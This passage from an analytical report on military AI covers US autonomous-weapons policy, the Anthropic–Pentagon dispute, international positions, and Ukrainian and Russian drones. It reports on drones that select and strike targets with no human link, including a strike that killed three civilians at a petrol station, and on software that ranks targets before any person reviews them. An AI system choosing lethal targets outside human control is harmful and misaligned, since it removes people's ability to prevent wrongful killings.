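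The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Even with a waiver, the weapon's design must allow for human judgment, and lawyers must still review the weapon. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver. It must also report to Congress every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

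The public learns much less about weapon reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The review procedure is demanding on paper, but outsiders cannot see how often a weapon fails it.

### What the directive leaves out

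Besides mines, the Department of Defense exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and anything that is not a weapon system. So a program that attacks an enemy's computer network without human approval needs no review under the directive, however much damage it might do. Software that recommends targets is also exempt if it is not part of a weapon, even when its recommendations determine whom a pilot bombs.

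*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would close this second gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is persuasive for software that makes those choices. It is harder to apply to a program that only sorts reports by date, although even sorting can affect a strike, because an analyst who reads from the top of the list may never reach the report that would have stopped it.

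Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, found that the 2023 version revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a working group to advise on reviews and a set of ethical principles, but no major new limits.

One of those principles requires the Pentagon to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that shows unintended behaviour. Nobody can contact the test drone after launch, so it would meet this requirement only if it could detect such behaviour and switch itself off. If the reviewers read the principle literally, they might reject a drone that the rest of the directive would allow.

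Project teams do not always follow such principles. In 2021 a Pentagon memo set out six tenets for "responsible AI", developed from the earlier ethical principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to give a rate for the whole department. But the office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the audit's director noted that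 the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

### "Always in the loop"

Pentagon officials describe the policy in stronger terms than the directive uses. In June 2026, one official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive, and the directive requires only a human *on* the loop for supervised autonomous weapons.

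The US military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how forces decide what to fire at, also considers moving beyond that promise. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 and did not publish it, but Bloomberg saw a copy and described it in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It then describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the change from a person initiating actions to AI initiating them is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7, like the step from approval to veto in the earlier example.

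The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps them responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the promise also depends on which decisions are "critical", which the official did not define. If the critical decision is to send a drone into a certain area for an hour, then a human was in the loop for it, whatever the drone goes on to attack. Contradicting the press statement would not in itself break an order, as violating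 the directive would.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The new directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and AI that the agencies adopt must be reliable and controllable.

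NSPM-11 defines controllability broadly, as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that fires by itself while someone watches could meet that definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, when it accuses America's competitors of disregarding it.

NSPM-11 also rescinds a 2024 national security memorandum and its "associated guidance". The guidance appears to include the White House framework described earlier, which barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from a president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex and a new policy on AI governance, either of which may contain a replacement.

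It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline or what, if anything, it changed. Searches in early December 2026 found neither an updated directive nor any report of one. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, but the public may not see that notice. The 2023 text is still the latest available.

Congress could put some of these rules into law, where a president could not remove them by memorandum. The Senate's June version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would have forbidden the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. NOTUS reports that the bill would also have required the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The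 provision on planning attacks would have extended the directive's standard from weapons to the software that helps choose targets. But the bill did not specify what human judgment would involve, so the Pentagon could argue that existing practice already complies.

Michael Horowitz co-wrote the 2015 account of meaningful human control and later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write humans' central role in decisions about force into law. The final bill was apparently unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts in Congress about a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon wants the command to start work by October 2027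 and to build uncrewed weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Anthropic's two exceptions

A company that supplies the military can set its own limits through its contracts or the way it trains a model. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was one of four AI companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

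The second ban was fairly narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. This is the argument from unpredictability, and a reliable enough model would remove the objection. The ban also did not keep Claude out of military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The report also found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

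The two sides fought over who gets to decide about a use that, as far as anyone knows, had not happened. Under Directive 3000.09 an autonomous weapon can be lawful and approved, so "all lawful uses" would include it. Anthropic's ban would in effect have given a supplier a veto over a weapon that three senior officials had reviewed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later objected that no private company should "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic's side of the argument is that the company knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and that a supplier of any other component can refuse to sell it for a purpose it can't safely serve.

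In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors'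 defence work.

The Washington majority relied on how Anthropic enforces its limits. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company willing to train contractual restrictions into a model might leave the Pentagon with a defence system that would "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

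Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was an American company that had built in its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat. Her reading of the law's purpose seems stronger, although the majority's practical worry is real, because a commander needs to know before a battle what a system will refuse to do. Directive 3000.09 also requires weapons to stop attacking in some circumstances, but the Pentagon decides what those are.

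On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

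NSPM-11 has meanwhile turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, because a contract clause does not by itself let a company disable a system, though a refusal trained into the model might. Even so, a company that follows Anthropic's example may lose its government contracts.

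Companies can also change their own policies without anyone's permission. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### Britain, Europe, China and Russia

Most governments that discuss autonomous weapons promise some form of human control, but they reject quite different things.

| Country | What it rejects | New binding rules |
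|---|---|---|
| United States | No category of autonomous weapon outright | Opposes a ban |
| United Kingdom | Weapons without "context-appropriate" human involvement | Has not joined calls to negotiate them |
| France | Weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Supports them |
| Germany | Lethal weapons outside meaningful human oversight | Supports them |
| China | Use of a narrowly defined class of fully autonomous weapons | Has supported a ban on using that class |
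| Russia | No category of its own; each state should decide how to exercise control | Opposes them |

Britain's promise is partly circular. Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. If British officials count planning before launch as appropriate involvement, the test drone is not fully autonomous and the promise does not cover it. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) places Britain closer to the United States than to France or Germany, partly because British and American forces work closely together. The Netherlands and several Nordic, Baltic and eastern European states also prefer flexible wording.

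Since 2021, France and Germany have promoted a "two-tier" approach, in which a treaty would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all others that have autonomous functions. France is more permissive about the second tier. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people exercise enough control throughout the weapons' life, including when programming them and setting the limits of a mission. This could allow the test drone. Germany insists that humans must make life-and-death decisions, which makes it much more doubtful that the drone would be allowed, though Germany also accepts that the necessary control depends on the weapon and the situation.

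The European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems. But the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, will finance a project only if people keep meaningful control over lethal decisions. Losing this funding is a more immediate penalty than most diplomatic statements carry.

China's position may exclude the fewest weapons, although it sounds the most like a ban. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it supported banning the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave states free to develop them. Its position paper that year defined such a weapon by five characteristics: it must be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout the task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The test drone is lethal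 and nobody can stop it, but China's definition would not cover it because it attacks only tanks. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that states should choose their own methods of control.

### The Geneva negotiations

Governments debate these positions in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. They have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

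In September 2025 a group of states including France and Germany said that the experts' draft text was good enough to begin negotiations. The group had 39 members according to the Lieber Institute and 42 according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain did not join, and the Lieber Institute says that both Britain and the United States have declined to support calls to negotiate a new binding treaty. The experts held further sessions in 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by the end of that year.

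The 2025 statement expresses a readiness to negotiate and does not require anyone to change or give up a weapon.

Supporters of binding rules cite dignity and accountability, and fear that autonomous weapons will not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Around 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. Supporters can also point to the United States, where the main rule on these weapons is a department directive, and where a president used a single memorandum to order a new version within 90 days. A treaty would be harder to rewrite, and it would give other states legal grounds to complain if a government ignored it.

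Opponents reply that the law of war already covers every weapon, so new rules would either repeat it or forbid weapons that could be used lawfully. The United States argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians, in which case a ban could lead to more deaths. American officials have also said that they may have to build autonomous weapons if their competitors do. Any treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a drone that waits for an operator's approval today will still wait after a software update.

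The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious problem, but it weakens a nonbinding agreement at least as much as a treaty. The argument that existing law is enough is harder to answer in general, because it depends on the weapon. A rule requiring an attack to end within a set time and area would add a definite limit to the law of war, and the Pentagon already asks for much the same in its own directive. A ban on weapons "completely outside human control" might add almost nothing, because every government can say it has none.

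The experts could also produce something like the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

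## Weapons that select their own targets, and the argument from speed

Soldiers and engineers were already automating parts of the decision to use force while diplomats negotiated over definitions. Some naval guns have been able to fire by themselves for decades, and the war in Ukraine has led to more automation in cheap attack drones. The main types appear below, from least to most automated.

| System | What a person decides | What a person can still stop | Evidence |
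|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | Everything, up to impact | The attack, while the radio link works | Well documented |
| Drone with target lock | Which object to hit, seconds before impact | Nothing once the link fails | Well documented, though hit rates are mostly claims |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on | Firing, if someone switches it off in time | The US Navy describes it publicly |
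| Loitering munition that searches | Area, duration and class of target, before launch | Depends on whether it has a link | Documented as a type, but models differ |
| V2U and some Molniya drones | Where to send it and what to train it on | Nothing, in versions without a radio | Parts known from wreckage, behaviour partly inferred |

### Piloted drones and target lock

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. A typical strike involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to CSIS. The pilot can turn the drone away in the last second if a child runs into view. But this control depends on a radio link, which the enemy jams. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units hit their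 targets only 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to around 80%.

*Terminal guidance*, or target lock, lets a drone finish its attack without the link to its pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew the company's Lupynis drone by hand and selected a car moving along a dirt road. A red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself into position over the last stretch, which can be up to 500 metres, or 18 seconds of flight at 100 km/h.

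A person still picks the target while looking at it. This is the same division of work as in the earlier missile case, which most accounts of meaningful human control accept. But if jamming cuts the link during those 18 seconds, nobody can call off the attack, even if the car turns out to hold a family.

Target lock has become common. According to Trench Art, short-range Ukrainian drones began using it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports that operators can lock onto people as well as vehicles. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the systems now on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop.

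The software varies in how much it recognises. The Lupynis uses a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The standard version of Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that originally cost about $300, does not identify its target. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. Only the operator judges whether the shape is a military vehicle.

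### Phalanx and other automatic defences

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects warships, automates the whole decision loop. It automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that in automatic mode it can do this without immediate human supervision.

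The crew's main decision comes earlier, when they switch the automatic mode on. They can also switch it off, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. To stop the gun from firing at the wrong object, someone has to notice the mistake and act within that time. While someone watches it, the gun is at level 6 or 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and in practice often closer to 7.

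In 2017 the Swedish arms research institute SIPRI surveyed weapons in service that could find and attack targets by themselves. Most were defensive, and their users intended them to fire without a person's approval only when there was too little time for anyone to respond, according to a summary in the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017). The Dutch peace organisation PAX worries about autonomous weapons in general but accepts that guns such as Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other types (*Increasing Complexity*, 2023).

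### Loitering munitions

SIPRI found one offensive exception, the loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area until it finds something to attack. People set the area, the duration and the category of target in advance. The drone in the test case works this way, and accounts of meaningful control disagree about this arrangement more than any other.

People select the targets for many loitering munitions. Usually, with Russia's Lancet, a reconnaissance drone films the area, and a crew at a ground station selects the target and sends its coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. One Lancet operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that he can switch on for terminal guidance during the final approach.

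The Lancet also shows why manufacturers' accounts need checking. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has reported successful strikes on fast naval drones, which suggested that the upgraded weapon could steer itself onto a difficult moving target. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering. The term "loitering munition" is a poor guide to what a weapon automates, so *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 models individually.

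### Russia's V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40–60 km. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself using AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

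Wreckage supports part of this. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 also contained mobile network modems, so operators could have had some contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them back.

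Other claims about the V2U are weaker. CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group. But the incident happened before the modems disappeared, so a person may have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that it is also unclear what the V2U's developers trained it to attack.

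A later strike, on 6 July 2026, left better evidence. A Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. These sources said the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which had an antenna or transmitted any radio signal. If the drone sent no video, no pilot could have been watching through its camera.

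Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, because the drone could have been following a fixed route. The stronger evidence came from the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Experts who read the code said the drone had learned to recognise and attack certain kinds of object, including propane tanks. The investigators think that operators sent the drone to that petrol station and that it picked a tank when it arrived. The drone missed the tank and hit the wall of a neighbouring building. The reporters saw two unexploded drones from other attacks but apparently not the remains of the one that killed the three people.

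If this account is right, the people who launched the drone chose the petrol station, and the machine chose only where on the site to aim. A lawyer could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous, since an operator had selected the target. But no one on the attacking side could see who was at the station when the drone arrived. People in Zaporizhzhia have since begun covering gas tanks with slanted plastic sheets to hide their shape from the cameras, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*.

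Ukrainian forces now detect dozens of Russian Molniya drones a day around Zaporizhzhia that can identify targets independently, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). In December 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee said that some of the AI-equipped drones Russia uses were fully autonomous, while others combined automatic and remote control (OBOZ.UA, *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*).

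### Ukraine's "Terminator mode"

The most extreme reported case, from Ukraine, has the least evidence behind it. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around mid-2024 soldiers sent ten quadcopters to an area near Chasiv Yar to destroy whatever they found there. The drones had no link to a person and sent back no video. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". His account appears in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

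Nobody has published footage, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy says it happened only once, because Ukrainian rules in effect require a person to make the final decision to strike. A major in a Ukrainian drone regiment denied using drones that select and attack targets without an operator. But according to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Both statements can be true if the army treats testing differently from regular use.

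### Software that assigns targets to many drones

A drone can also receive its target from other software. Ukraine needs a shared system to keep track of its drones, because it has around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. According to CSIS, Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and sightings that civilians report through a chatbot. Units use it to share live video with AI analysis, to distinguish friends from enemies and to keep their drones out of one another's way. Russia is building a rival system called Svod, and the Pentagon's nearest equivalent is Maven.

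Software such as Delta can allocate tasks, for example by assigning a target to the nearest unit with a suitable drone. CSIS expects such software eventually to make every decision from detection to strike. For now, a commander still decides on each attack, so Delta mostly works as a decision-support system.

CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including one "running as the software that commands" a munition. This would cover a program on a server that picks forty vehicles and assigns one to each of forty drones, which then attack without anyone's approval. An official who inspected only the drones would not see this selection, since each drone attacks just the target it receives.

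That definition would cover the program in this example but not Delta as CSIS describes it. CSIS then goes further, saying the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This broader version would cover Delta and probably the software that plans fuel deliveries. The narrower version is more workable because it depends on whether a person makes a decision between the software's choice and the strike. CSIS also wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now to avoid falling behind Russia, so neither version is mainly a call for restraint.

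The CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than selecting and attacking a target, such as planning the whole mission from a general goal.

### The argument from speed

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that an enemy's systems can decide in microseconds while human control "takes minutes, hours and sometimes days". If Russia uses AI to make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, he said, Ukraine has lost. He sells AI drones, but many officers and analysts who do not sell them reason in a similar way. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

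1. Attacks come faster than people can react.
2. Jamming will cut the links between people and their weapons.
3. Adversaries will automate, and the slower side will lose.
4. Therefore people must leave the loop.

A sailor has no time to study a missile that is ten seconds away, but attacks on ground targets seldom leave so little time. For example, a drone flying 20 km at 100 km/h to reach a truck takes 12 minutes, so removing a person who needs ten seconds to confirm the target would shorten the operation by little more than 1%. A decision that takes hours or days, as in Azhnyuk's comparison, is slow because it passes through several offices. An army can avoid much of that delay by letting a junior officer decide.

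A more convincing version of the premise is that a smaller army may run out of pilots before it runs out of drones, because one pilot can fly only one drone at a time. But choosing a target takes much less labour than flying a drone to it. If Ukraine made 300,000 drone attacks in a month and someone spent a full minute choosing each target, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 people working 160 hours each. The real number of people would be several times higher, because attacks come in bursts and someone has to be on duty at night, but it would still be small for an army at war. Automating the flying would save most of the labour and leave the choice of target to a person.

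Jamming is the main reason for most of the automation in Ukraine. Target lock already deals with much of it, because a person chooses the target before the link fails. Some units avoid jamming by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, although the cable adds weight and limits range and payload. Fixed targets are easier still, since a planner can choose an airfield or a bridge days ahead and the drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks in June 2025, people had chosen the bases beforehand, and Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route.

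The premise is strongest when the target can move, is too far away to reach by cable, and cannot be seen before the drone's link fails. A commander must then either give up the attack or let the drone search. This is a real military disadvantage, and it will grow if jamming spreads. It is a much stronger reason to let drones search for tanks behind enemy lines, where civilians may be few, than to let them search a city.

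Russia is clearly automating, as the V2U and the Molniya show. Its opponents need an effective answer, but they do not necessarily have to automate the same step. The answer might be better jamming-resistant target lock or guns that shoot down incoming drones. Azhnyuk's example, in which an enemy uses AI to attack and a defender refuses to use it in defence, is an argument for automating defence. The advantage of full autonomy is also uncertain. Lee says that Russia's automatic target recognition produces many false positives, and a drone that attacks the wrong object wastes its warhead.

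The argument from speed leads to a dangerous conclusion because both sides can use it. Small Wars Journal warns that if one side launches swarms that attack without approval, others will feel forced to automate their defences, and machines could then escalate a crisis before anyone has time to calm it. It compares this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive a market down within minutes. If each side would rather automate than be the only one that doesn't, but both would prefer that neither did, the argument's premise supports an agreement not to automate at least as much as it supports automation. Any such agreement would face the same verification problem as a treaty.

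The conclusion is also too broad. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people must leave some of the five steps in "the loop" in some situations. A person can stop steering the drone and still choose its target. Azhnyuk's company currently works this way, and he told NPR that the human ultimately decides how to use a tool. He also said that if Ukraine loses, there will be no way to argue about the ethics of AI. That would be a strong reason to accept whatever survival requires, but he would still have to show that survival requires machines to choose the targets.

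### Stopping missiles and attacking people

The threshold rule from the school gun detector also shows why Phalanx is easier to accept than a drone that hunts for trucks. If a ship's gun fails to fire at a real missile, the crew may die, while firing at empty air wastes ammunition, so the gun should fire even when a real missile is unlikely. If a drone fails to attack a real target, the truck escapes for now, but attacking the wrong truck may kill a family. If that mistake is 99 times worse than a miss, the drone should attack only when the probability that it has the right truck is above 99%. Lee's description of Russian systems suggests nothing close to that level of certainty.

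That ratio is only an illustration. The Navy lists aircraft among Phalanx's targets, and firing at a crewed one by mistake would do enormous harm. Whether people are likely to be in or near the target therefore matters more than whether the weapon is defensive. A sentry gun that guards a base is also defensive, but it may fire at a farmer who walks towards the fence. The Pentagon's directive partly follows this distinction, since the autonomous defences that it exempts from senior review may not select people as targets.

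### Tempo as a choice

The captain of a ship under missile attack cannot control when the missile arrives, but a commander who sends drones to look for targets usually decides when they fly, how many go at once and how long each person has to look at what they find. Much of the time pressure in the argument from speed therefore results from earlier decisions. For example, if an army buys ten times as many drones without training more people to choose targets, those people will be too slow to keep up.

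Commanders have good reasons to want a high tempo. An enemy gun that is shelling their troops may move within minutes, and soldiers can die while commanders wait for a second opinion. But that urgency applies only to particular kinds of target and doesn't justify rushing decisions about the others. Small Wars Journal expects commanders to start treating the removal of people from these decisions as a practical necessity before any policy approves it. One way to test that necessity is to ask who set the tempo and whether a slower one would have done any harm.

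In Zaporizhzhia, for example, jamming might explain why the Russians used a drone with no radio, but speed cannot explain why they let it pick its own aim point at a civilian petrol station. A petrol station doesn't move, and nobody at one is about to fire a missile. Russia's total use of the drone was also low enough for a few people to review. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, an average of three an hour along the whole front.

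### Would machines obey the law of war better?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons, most prominently the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, which machines do not feel. A machine does not have to shoot first to save its own life, so it could wait until it was more certain. It could also record everything it did. The argument is a serious one because soldiers have a terrible record in many wars.

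Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, replies in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a human drone pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, while an algorithm reacts whenever the camera's picture matches patterns from its training, regardless of who is nearby. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. His point about patterns describes the current drones well, but it doesn't rule out every possible machine, because a future system might also look for bystanders.

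An autonomous weapon will not panic, but it will also carry out an unlawful order, and better target recognition would not change that. If the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose to attack a petrol station and the drone did roughly what they had prepared it to do. With more accurate software, it would have hit the propane tank. A weapon will comply with the law of war only as well as the people who choose its targets do, unless its designers build in limits that those people cannot remove.

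Without a data link, a drone may leave no video or operator's log, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny, according to Small Wars Journal. But investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for by reading its computer, and they could not have read a pilot's intentions this way. The data was readable only because the Russians had left it unencrypted.

The comparison with a frightened soldier also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a pilot who sits in a bunker and uses target lock. This pilot is already out of immediate danger, can take time to look, and has a machine to improve the aim. For Arkin's argument to hold, a drone choosing targets alone would have to make fewer unlawful attacks than this pilot in the same conditions. The machine is almost certainly better at shooting down a missile, but the evidence from Ukraine so far suggests that it is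 worse at deciding whether the people around a truck are soldiers.

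## AI that recommends targets for human approval

In the most disputed military uses of AI since 2023, in Gaza and Iran, software helped propose what or whom to attack, people approved the strikes, and ordinary aircraft and missiles carried them out, not autonomous weapons. Israel and the United States both say that a person made the final decision on every attack. That may well be true, but the software has already passed over many other possible targets before a person looks at a proposed one.

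### From sensor data to a ranked list

Much about these systems is secret, but public accounts of American and Israeli software describe roughly the same sequence:

1. Engineers connect the sources, such as drone video, satellite radar, intercepted messages and databases of known military sites.
2. Classifiers search the data. Some look for objects in images, while others score people by how closely their phone use, movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters.
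3. Someone sets a threshold, and the software drops everything that scores below it.
4. The software ranks what is left, for instance by military importance.
5. An analyst checks each nomination and decides whether to send it on.
6. Planners choose a weapon and a time, and estimate the harm to civilians.
7. A legal adviser reviews the intelligence and the plan.
8. A commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back, and may still call it off if the situation changes.

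Official statements about human control usually refer to the commander's approval, but the threshold and the ranking can matter as much, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a database holds 400 lawful targets, and the staff have time to examine 100 of them before the first aircraft take off. One ranking puts remote radar stations first, while another starts with barracks in crowded towns. A careful commander might approve nearly all of the 100 in either case, but striking the targets on the second list would probably kill many more civilians. The commander could ask for a different ranking, but would first have to notice what was missing from the top of the list.

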